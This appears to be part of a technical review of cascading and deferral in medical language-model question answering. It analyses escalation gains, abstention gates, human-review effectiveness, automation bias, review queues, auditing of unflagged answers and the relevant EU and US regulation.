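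**When escalation helps.** When the small model gets a question wrong, the large model may get it wrong too. In the Gemma test, disagreement predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.87, but the AUROC for predicting whether the large model would fix them was only 0.73. On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, both models usually lacked the fact, so a search would have made more sense than escalating.

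Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, turns this into a formula. Let $\pi$ be a model's accuracy, and let $A$ be the AUROC with which the small model's confidence separates that model's right answers from its wrong ones. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy over escalating at random is

$$\pi_S(1-\pi_S)\left(A_S-\tfrac12\right)-\pi_L(1-\pi_L)\left(A_L-\tfrac12\right)$$

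where $S$ is the small model and $L$ the large one. Suppose the small model is right 60% of the time with $A_S = 0.85$, and the large one 80% of the time. If the small model's confidence is unrelated to the large model's errors ($A_L = 0.5$), the gain is 8.4 points. If both models struggle with the same questions and $A_L$ is 0.75, it falls to 4.4.

Bouchard tested cascades built from eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing three or more models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons and at most 0.43 points in the rest. Bouchard left out scores based on repeated sampling because of their cost, so the cascades relied on token probabilities and trained predictors. Still, the result is a good reason to send a question to a person rather than a third model after one stronger model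 has failed.

Other recent results differ mainly in how well the first model suits the task:

- *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) accepted an answer when two models agreed and called a panel of four when they didn't. This matched the full panel's accuracy at close to the cost of two calls, and did much better on hard problems than spending the same number of calls on samples from one model.
- *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) cut the cost of grading educational assessments by 49% to 81%, using the small model's confidence as the trigger.
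- *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (2026) found that most of its cascades were no more accurate than the better of their two models. In one case the first model was so weak that the system escalated 95% of the questions, which left almost nothing to save.

Developers should choose the first model in a cascade by how well it detects its own mistakes. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) put prices on errors and delays, and found that Llama 3.1 405B was unimpressive alone but worked very well as the first model because it was good at checking its own answers. That cascade beat the second model alone in most scenarios, even with errors priced at up to $10,000 each.

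The main goal of all these studies is to save money. A hospital that uses such a cascade still needs a separate check on the answers where the cheap model's samples agree.

### Two systems that combine several signals

Kapadia and Masum (2026), in *Agentic Hallucination Risk Scoring for Medical LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification*, apply escalation to medical answers. A specialised medical model answers the question, and the system calculates five uncertainty signals from the response. If the signals suggest a high risk, the system escalates the answer to a GPT model, which supplies clinical knowledge for a revision. No doctor is involved at this step.

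The reported safety increase on three sets of biomedical questions is "up to 38%". This is the best result, obtained with the most sensitive threshold, and it isn't clear from the abstract what the percentage is a share of. A fall in errors from 10% to 6.2% would be a 38% improvement, and so would a fall from 50% to 31%. The figure is based on answers to test questions and doesn't measure harm to patients.

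A step called Revert Baseline restores the original answer so that the revision never lowers performance, and Kapadia and Masum report no deterioration in any configuration. Live questions have no answer key, so nobody can be certain which version is worse. Reverting also means showing an answer that the system has already flagged as risky. That is sensible on a benchmark that requires an answer to every question, but a hospital would do better to withhold both versions when the revision doesn't resolve the uncertainty.

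Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, combines an instruction to abstain with an external gate. The gate uses three numbers between 0 and 1: agreement among three samples ($A$), similarity between the answers to the original question and a reworded one ($P$), and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text ($C$). It blocks the answer if

$$1-\frac{A+P+C}{3} > 0.55$$

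The main test had 50 questions, and models should have abstained on 40 of them because the supplied text was missing, irrelevant or contradictory. The table gives the share of all 50 questions that each model either answered wrongly or answered when it should have abstained.

| Model | No protection | Instruction | Gate | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
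| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that near-zero hallucination required both mechanisms. The table doesn't support this for the two GPT-4o models, where the instruction alone did as well, and for GPT-3.5 adding the gate prevented only one more error. The combined system's overall accuracy of 96% to 98% is also less impressive than it sounds, because a system that refused every question would have scored 80%.

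The gate performed worst when two supplied sources contradicted each other. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini repeated one source's claim, and the gate let through seven of the ten answers. Hintsanen suggests checking the sources directly for contradictions, which would suit a medicines service that searches several documents.

The instruction also led GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to each refuse one of the ten questions they should have answered, while the gate alone refused none. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate, and the true figure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) also found that its smallest reference models chose an "unknown" option on questions that had an answer.

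A second test used 100 questions with no supporting text, and abstaining was always correct. GPT-3.5 abstained on 62 with the instruction and on all 100 with the gate. With no text, $C$ is zero, so an answer passes only if $A$ and $P$ add up to at least 1.35 out of 2. A rule that refuses whenever the search finds nothing would have done as well without the samples. The combined system needs about 22 model calls per question, so a developer should try the instruction and that simple rule first.

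### What happens to people who get no answer

These tests only score whether a refusal was correct, but the user still has a problem to solve. Some users will ask another chatbot. Marimuthu and colleagues cite an OpenAI report that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health, so this option is already familiar and easy to reach.

Whether withholding helps can depend on where people go next. In the hospital example, 35% of the withheld answers were wrong. Suppose everyone who gets a refusal asks either a pharmacist, who is wrong 2% of the time, or another chatbot, which is wrong on half of these difficult questions. If half of them choose the chatbot, 26% end up with a wrong answer, which is better than 35%. If 80% choose it, 40% end up with a wrong answer, and the hospital would have done better to show its own answers. The break-even point is about 69% choosing the chatbot.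 These numbers are invented, but a service could estimate its own numbers by following up with a sample of people after a refusal.

A delayed answer can do harm even when it is right. Emergency contraceptive pills work less well the later someone takes them, so a person who asks on Friday evening and gets a reply on Monday may have lost the benefit. When the system refuses to answer, it should therefore name someone who can help now and say exactly which point needs checking. "I can't confirm whether this is safe with your blood pressure tablets" is more useful than "I can't help with that" because it gives the user a question to take to a pharmacist.

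Refusals may also be more common for some demographic groups than for others. In *Behavioral Coherence* (2025), models completed a survey about abortion stigma as 627 simulated people. Llama 3.1 8B refused for about 8% to 10% of them in each run, but it refused for 75.0% of those whose race was given as "Other", compared with 8.1% of those described as White. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) also found that words naming a demographic group can make a model refuse a harmless request.

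Those refusals came from safety training, not disagreement between samples, so they don't show that a disagreement check would treat people unequally. It still might, for example if samples vary more when someone writes in a second language or asks about a rare condition. Error rates alone would not reveal this, because a service could withhold 10% of answers from fluent English speakers and 40% from everyone else and still have a selective risk of 5% in both groups. The service should report each group's coverage next to its error rate, and direct human help to the groups with the lowest coverage.

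## What human review adds and where it fails

When a system passes a withheld answer to a person, the fifth premise holds only if that person does better than the model. The warning also has to flag the wrong answers, or they won't reach the person.

Suppose a hospital's model answers 1,000 questions and gets 150 wrong. The system flags 300 questions, which include 90 of the errors, and reviewers correct 80% of those. This removes 72 errors and leaves 78: 18 that the reviewers missed and 60 that the system never flagged. In general, if there are $E$ errors, the system flags a share $s$ of them and reviewers correct a share $a$ of the flagged ones, the number left is

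$$E(1-sa)$$

The table gives the number of errors left out of 150.

| Errors flagged | Reviewers correct 60% | Reviewers correct 80% | Reviewers correct 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (40%) | 114 | 102 | 90 |
| 90 (60%) | 96 | 78 | 60 |
| 120 (80%) | 78 | 54 | 30 |
| 150 (100%) | 60 | 30 | 0 |

Because $s$ and $a$ multiply, raising the lower one helps most. In this hospital, the lower one is the share of errors flagged. Perfect reviewers would still leave 60 errors, while flagging every error with the same reviewers would leave 30.

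Flagging more answers would improve the warning but require many more reviews. The 700 unflagged answers contain 60 errors, or 8.6%, and if their samples all agree, the disagreement score can't be used to choose which ones to check. The hospital would have to pick extra answers at random, and its reviewers would need to read about 260 more to bring the total remaining errors down to 60. If the hospital had time for 300 more reviews, having one reviewer check 300 random unflagged answers would correct about 21 more errors. Having a second reviewer check every flagged answer would correct about 14, assuming the two reviewers' misses are independent.

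Reviewers can also change right answers to wrong ones. If they do this to 5% of the 210 right answers among those flagged, they add about ten errors, but the flagged questions still end up with about 270 right answers instead of 210. Review would lower accuracy on these questions if reviewers spoiled more than about a third of the right answers, or if they corrected only 20% of the errors and spoiled more than 9% of the right answers.

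### Which questions to send to a person

Research on *learning to defer* treats this as a choice between two decision makers, either of whom can be wrong. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that a system makes the fewest errors if it defers a case $x$ whenever

$$\max_y P(Y=y \mid x) \le P(M=Y \mid x)$$

where $Y$ is the right answer and $M$ is the expert's. The left side is the chance that the best possible automated answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is. With a fixed language model, the left side becomes the calibrated probability that the displayed answer is right.

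Escalating a question helps most when the reviewer is much more likely than the model to be right, which is not always when the samples disagree most. Suppose the samples split over whether to admit an emergency patient, and on such questions the model is right 55% of the time and a doctor 60%. Suppose also that the samples mostly agree on a dose for a patient with kidney disease, where the model is right 85% of the time and a pharmacist with the patient's record 98%. Escalating the admission question raises the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points and escalating the dose question raises it by 13, but ranking by disagreement would send the admission question first.

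Mozannar and Sontag also explain why it can be a mistake to train a model alone and add deferral afterwards. In their example, an expert perfectly classifies the larger of two groups of cases. A simple model trained on all the cases fits neither group well, whereas one trained to handle only the smaller group can leave the rest to the expert. A hospital that rents a language model can't retrain it this way, but it can still learn when to defer if it has the reviewers' own answers to the calibration questions, along with the model's answers and the correct ones.

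CoDoC, a system from Google and DeepMind, learns when to defer to clinicians on medical scans without changing the diagnostic model. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) gave it the model's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true diagnosis for past cases. CoDoC uses these to estimate how the model and the clinicians compare at each score, and it defers to the clinicians at scores where they do better.

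They tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 British women. The normal practice is for two readers to examine each scan, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC decided which scans needed this process, the number of women recalled for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000, with the same cancer detection rate. The number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. (The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the results, 96.1% and 96.9%, work out to about 20%.)

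The tuberculosis results show more about when a person helps. All five commercial AI systems tested read chest X-rays better than the radiologists did. CoDoC still improved three of them by sending some X-rays to a radiologist, so a reviewer who is worse overall can help by making different mistakes. It did not improve the two strongest systems. Even a much more flexible rule tuned on the test cases would barely have helped, so the cause was a lack of useful differences between the AI and the radiologists. A hospital could run the same check before hiring reviewers.

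Ordinary deferral did less well in a later test on chest X-rays. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used real radiologists' readings of 324 images. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate, the radiologists 91.9%, and a system that chose between them 92.0%. When the system could also send a case to a radiologist together with the AI's suggestions, accuracy rose to 97.5%. The set is small, and the researchers pooled the radiologists into a single artificial expert. A version of the system that used only the condition being checked for, not the image, did as well as any other. A developer could therefore start with a simple list of whether the AI or human reviewers do better on each type of question.

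Human reviewers may not be more accurate than the language model they are checking. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for doctors with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Written cases favour the model because they contain everything it needs to know, whereas a doctor on a ward can examine the patient. Still, a service should compare its reviewers with its model on the flagged questions before relying on the reviewers.

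The system should also decide whether to escalate a question before its models confer. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer medical questions in different specialist roles, read a joint report and vote again. Across three open-weight models and two question sets, agreement before the report detected wrong final answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.69. Agreement after the report had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.57, close to chance. When only the dissenting copy had the right answer, it switched to the majority's wrong one in 59% to 72% of cases.

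When all three copies ended in agreement on American licensing questions, their answer was right 81% to 94% of the time if they had agreed from the start, but only 58% to 63% of the time if they had first split two to one. A system that keeps only the final vote would treat both groups alike.

### How people react when a system defers

CoDoC's results come from simulations that combine the AI's output with readings clinicians had already made. This assumes that people decide the same way when they know a system has deferred to them. Two experiments contradict that assumption, in different directions.

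Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. An AI had deferred on all of the photographs, which were chosen so that it was right on half of them. People were right 58.4% of the time with no information about the AI and 61.9% of the time when told only that it had deferred, perhaps because they expected a hard image and looked more carefully.

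Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate on average. Compared with no information, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. The AI tended to fail on images that people also found hard, so they were less confident in their own judgement and its mistakes influenced them more.

Given those two figures, showing reviewers the AI's prediction neither raises nor lowers average accuracy if the AI is right on about 63% of the deferred cases. In the hospital example, 70% of the flagged answers are right, so showing them might raise average accuracy slightly. But that gain would come from reviewers leaving right answers alone, while they would miss more of the errors they are there to catch. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results would carry over to other tasks or to experts.

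Telling people that an AI had deferred had a worse effect in a medical setting. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of these, and the AI scored each condition separately. One group saw all the AI's scores. For the other, the researchers used the known diagnoses to replace every wrong score and a few right ones with "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions with hidden or potentially harmful scores.

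| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing score to mean that the condition was absent, or that conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily.

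This is a serious problem for any system that shows the part of an answer its samples agree on and leaves the rest to a clinician. A clearer notice may not solve it. The clinicians already had to confirm that deferral meant no opinion either way before they could continue, and they rated the likelihood of all three conditions for every patient. Experience with decision-support software might help. Missed treatments rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used it before and by 13 points among the others, but the two groups also differed in age and profession.

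### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer could see the model's answer, all the conflicting samples, or neither until they have formed their own view. Showing the answer saves time but can bias the reviewer towards it.

Wrong suggestions can make human reviewers much less accurate. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers.

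If the hospital's reviewers corrected only 46% of the flagged errors, about 109 of the 150 errors would remain instead of 78. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the radiologists had no warning that a suggestion might be wrong, while a flag gives the reviewers that warning.

Showing reviewers the model's explanation does not reliably improve their judgment. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not it was right. It also cites evidence that making people think before they see the model's advice reduces over-reliance but does not make them better at judging when to rely on it.

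Sources look more useful. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers and increased reliance on right ones. This fits a finding in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, that people rely on AI more when its output is harder to check. For example, a pharmacist who already has the formulary entry open can easily check the answer, and so has less reason to trust the model.

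Unlike a single answer, conflicting samples show a reviewer exactly what is in doubt. But a four-to-one split looks like a vote, and the right answer may not be among the samples. If the samples for the sotorasib question split between G12C and G12D, a hurried reviewer may simply choose between those two, and may do the same on another question where both options are wrong.

For answers that could do serious harm, the safest order is probably this:

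1. Show the question, the patient's details and the trusted source, and say which point needs checking, such as the target mutation. Do not show any model answers.
2. Have the reviewer record an answer.
3. Show one sample from each meaning cluster, without the counts, and ask the reviewer to explain any difference that would change treatment.

The reviewer can then catch a forgotten warning by reading the samples, which did not influence the first judgement. This takes longer, so for low-risk questions it may be better to show everything at once. Neither Bondi's nor Jabbour's experiment showed people several conflicting answers, so a hospital should try both designs on cases with known answers before choosing.

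A review system can also record how reviewers work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) studied 77 people who used a chatbot that the researchers had seeded with plausible misinformation. Those who relied on it too much kept going back to its responses throughout the task. A review system could log whether the reviewer opened the source before approving an answer. This measure is crude, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answer.

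### Queues, tired reviewers and experts who disagree

Reviewing 300 flagged questions at five minutes each takes 25 hours, which requires just over three full-time reviewers if the questions arrive in a day. Waiting times grow sharply as reviewers approach their limit. In the standard model of a queue with random arrivals and varying review times, the average time to get a reply is $1/(c-\lambda)$ hours, where $c$ is the number of questions reviewers can handle per hour and $\lambda$ is the number that arrive per hour. If reviewers can handle 12 questions an hour, the average is 20 minutes when nine arrive each hour and an hour when 11 arrive, and the queue keeps growing when 12 or more arrive.

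Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how the threshold should respond to a queue. Let $h$ be the chance that an answer with a given level of agreement is right and $c_e$ the cost of showing a wrong one. The system should defer if

$$c_e(1-h) > M(b)$$

where $M(b)$ is the cost of a review plus the cost of the delay it adds for others when $b$ questions are already waiting. As the queue lengthens, $M(b)$ usually rises and the system shows riskier answers. On medical exam questions with a small Qwen model, a policy that took the queue into account did much better than one that ignored it whenever reviewers were too slow to keep up.

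A hospital should be careful about copying a rule that adjusts the review threshold to experts' workload, because a patient who asks on a busy day would get a less reliable answer than one who asks on a quiet day. The rule also only allows showing the answer or sending it to an expert, and it assumes that experts are always right. A medicines service can instead keep its threshold fixed and use another fallback when the queue is full, such as approved text or a phone number.

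Reviewers also become less accurate as they tire. Mou and Wynn (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, feed an expert's recent record of right and wrong decisions into the deferral rule to predict when the expert's accuracy will change. They report better decisions than earlier methods in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. Getting this record is difficult in practice, since a hospital may not learn for weeks whether a pharmacist's advice was right.

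One way to measure how many errors reviewers catch is to plant answers with known errors in their queue. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 66% and 90%. Comparing the rate early and late in a shift would show whether fatigue matters, but measuring the difference well takes several hundred planted errors. The system must never send the planted answers to patients.

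Two qualified reviewers may disagree about whether an answer is acceptable. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies in which people judged the reliability of a model's answers to health questions. Panels generally had five or fewer members, and common weaknesses included subjective judgements and unstandardised criteria. An error rate measured by such a panel depends partly on who its members were.

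Narrower questions can reduce disagreement between reviewers. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), four lawyers described how they review an answer. They split it into separate assertions, check whether each is correct and relevant, and look for important omissions. The researchers built software that splits and labels answers in this way, and lawyers who used it agreed with each other more often. A review form could follow the same steps, with a separate field for missing warnings.

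When two reviewers see the same case, they should answer separately before discussing it. Nguyen and colleagues cite research in which combining people's independent diagnoses improved accuracy, while seeing other people's estimates only narrowed the range of opinion. If the reviewers still disagree after checking the source, the evidence itself may be unsettled, and the patient should be told that.

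### Auditing the answers that nobody flagged

In the hospital example, flagged answers end up more reliable after human review than unflagged ones. If reviewers don't change any right answers to wrong ones, 6% of the reviewed answers are wrong, compared with 8.6% of the unflagged answers. Yet patients and staff may assume that an answer without a flag has passed a check. The page should label the answers that a person has reviewed and should not describe unflagged answers as verified.

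The hospital can find out how many unflagged answers are wrong only by checking some of them. Saketos and colleagues show that a system that learns only from the questions it escalates can go wrong because it gets no feedback on the answers it shows. If a few answers at some level of agreement happen to be right, the system may overestimate accuracy at that level and stop escalating those questions, which leaves it no feedback to correct the estimate. Their method starts with a pessimistic estimate of accuracy and escalates until there is enough evidence to stop. But it assumes that accuracy at each level stays the same, so the hospital would still need to check some unflagged answers after a model update.

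If a share $e$ of the unflagged answers is wrong and auditors recognise a share $d$ of errors, the chance that $n$ random audits find at least one is

$$1-(1-de)^n$$

If auditors recognise every error, they need as many audits for a 95% chance of finding at least one as it takes to certify a single threshold with no errors. For an error rate of 5%, that is 59 audits. The table gives the number needed if they recognise only 80% of errors.

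| Unflagged answers that are wrong | Audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 36 |
| 5% | 74 |
| 2% | 186 |
| 1% | 373 |
| 0.5% | 748 |

Finding one error shows only that errors occur, so estimating how common they are requires auditing many answers. If 400 audits turn up 34 errors, the true error rate is probably between about 6% and 12%, not counting errors the auditors missed.

The audited answers should be a random sample, because staff who choose the answers themselves tend to pick odd-looking ones and miss repeated errors. For a rare but dangerous type of question, such as warfarin doses, the hospital can audit a larger share and weight the results when it calculates the overall rate. Mixing the audited answers, unmarked, into the normal review queue also helps, since reviewers who know an answer was not flagged may read it less carefully.

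### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

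These duties apply to AI in medical devices that need an outside body's approval, and to systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. A chatbot that only explains the benefit rules may fall outside them. The Act as passed in 2024 applied the duties from August 2026 to most high-risk systems and from August 2027 to those in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates, to December 2027 at the latest for the first group and August 2028 at the latest for the second. Because the dates are unsettled, a developer should check the current text of the Act.

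American law excludes some decision-support software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device, but only if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations and do not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify. A formulary entry gives a doctor a basis to review, but agreement among five samples does not. The law is binding, but the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on this exemption is not.

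Regulators in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom also published joint principles for medical AI in 2021, asking developers to assess how well people and software perform together. Those principles are not binding either. Neither they nor Article 14 sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, so a hospital has to set that figure itself and measure whether its reviewers reach it.
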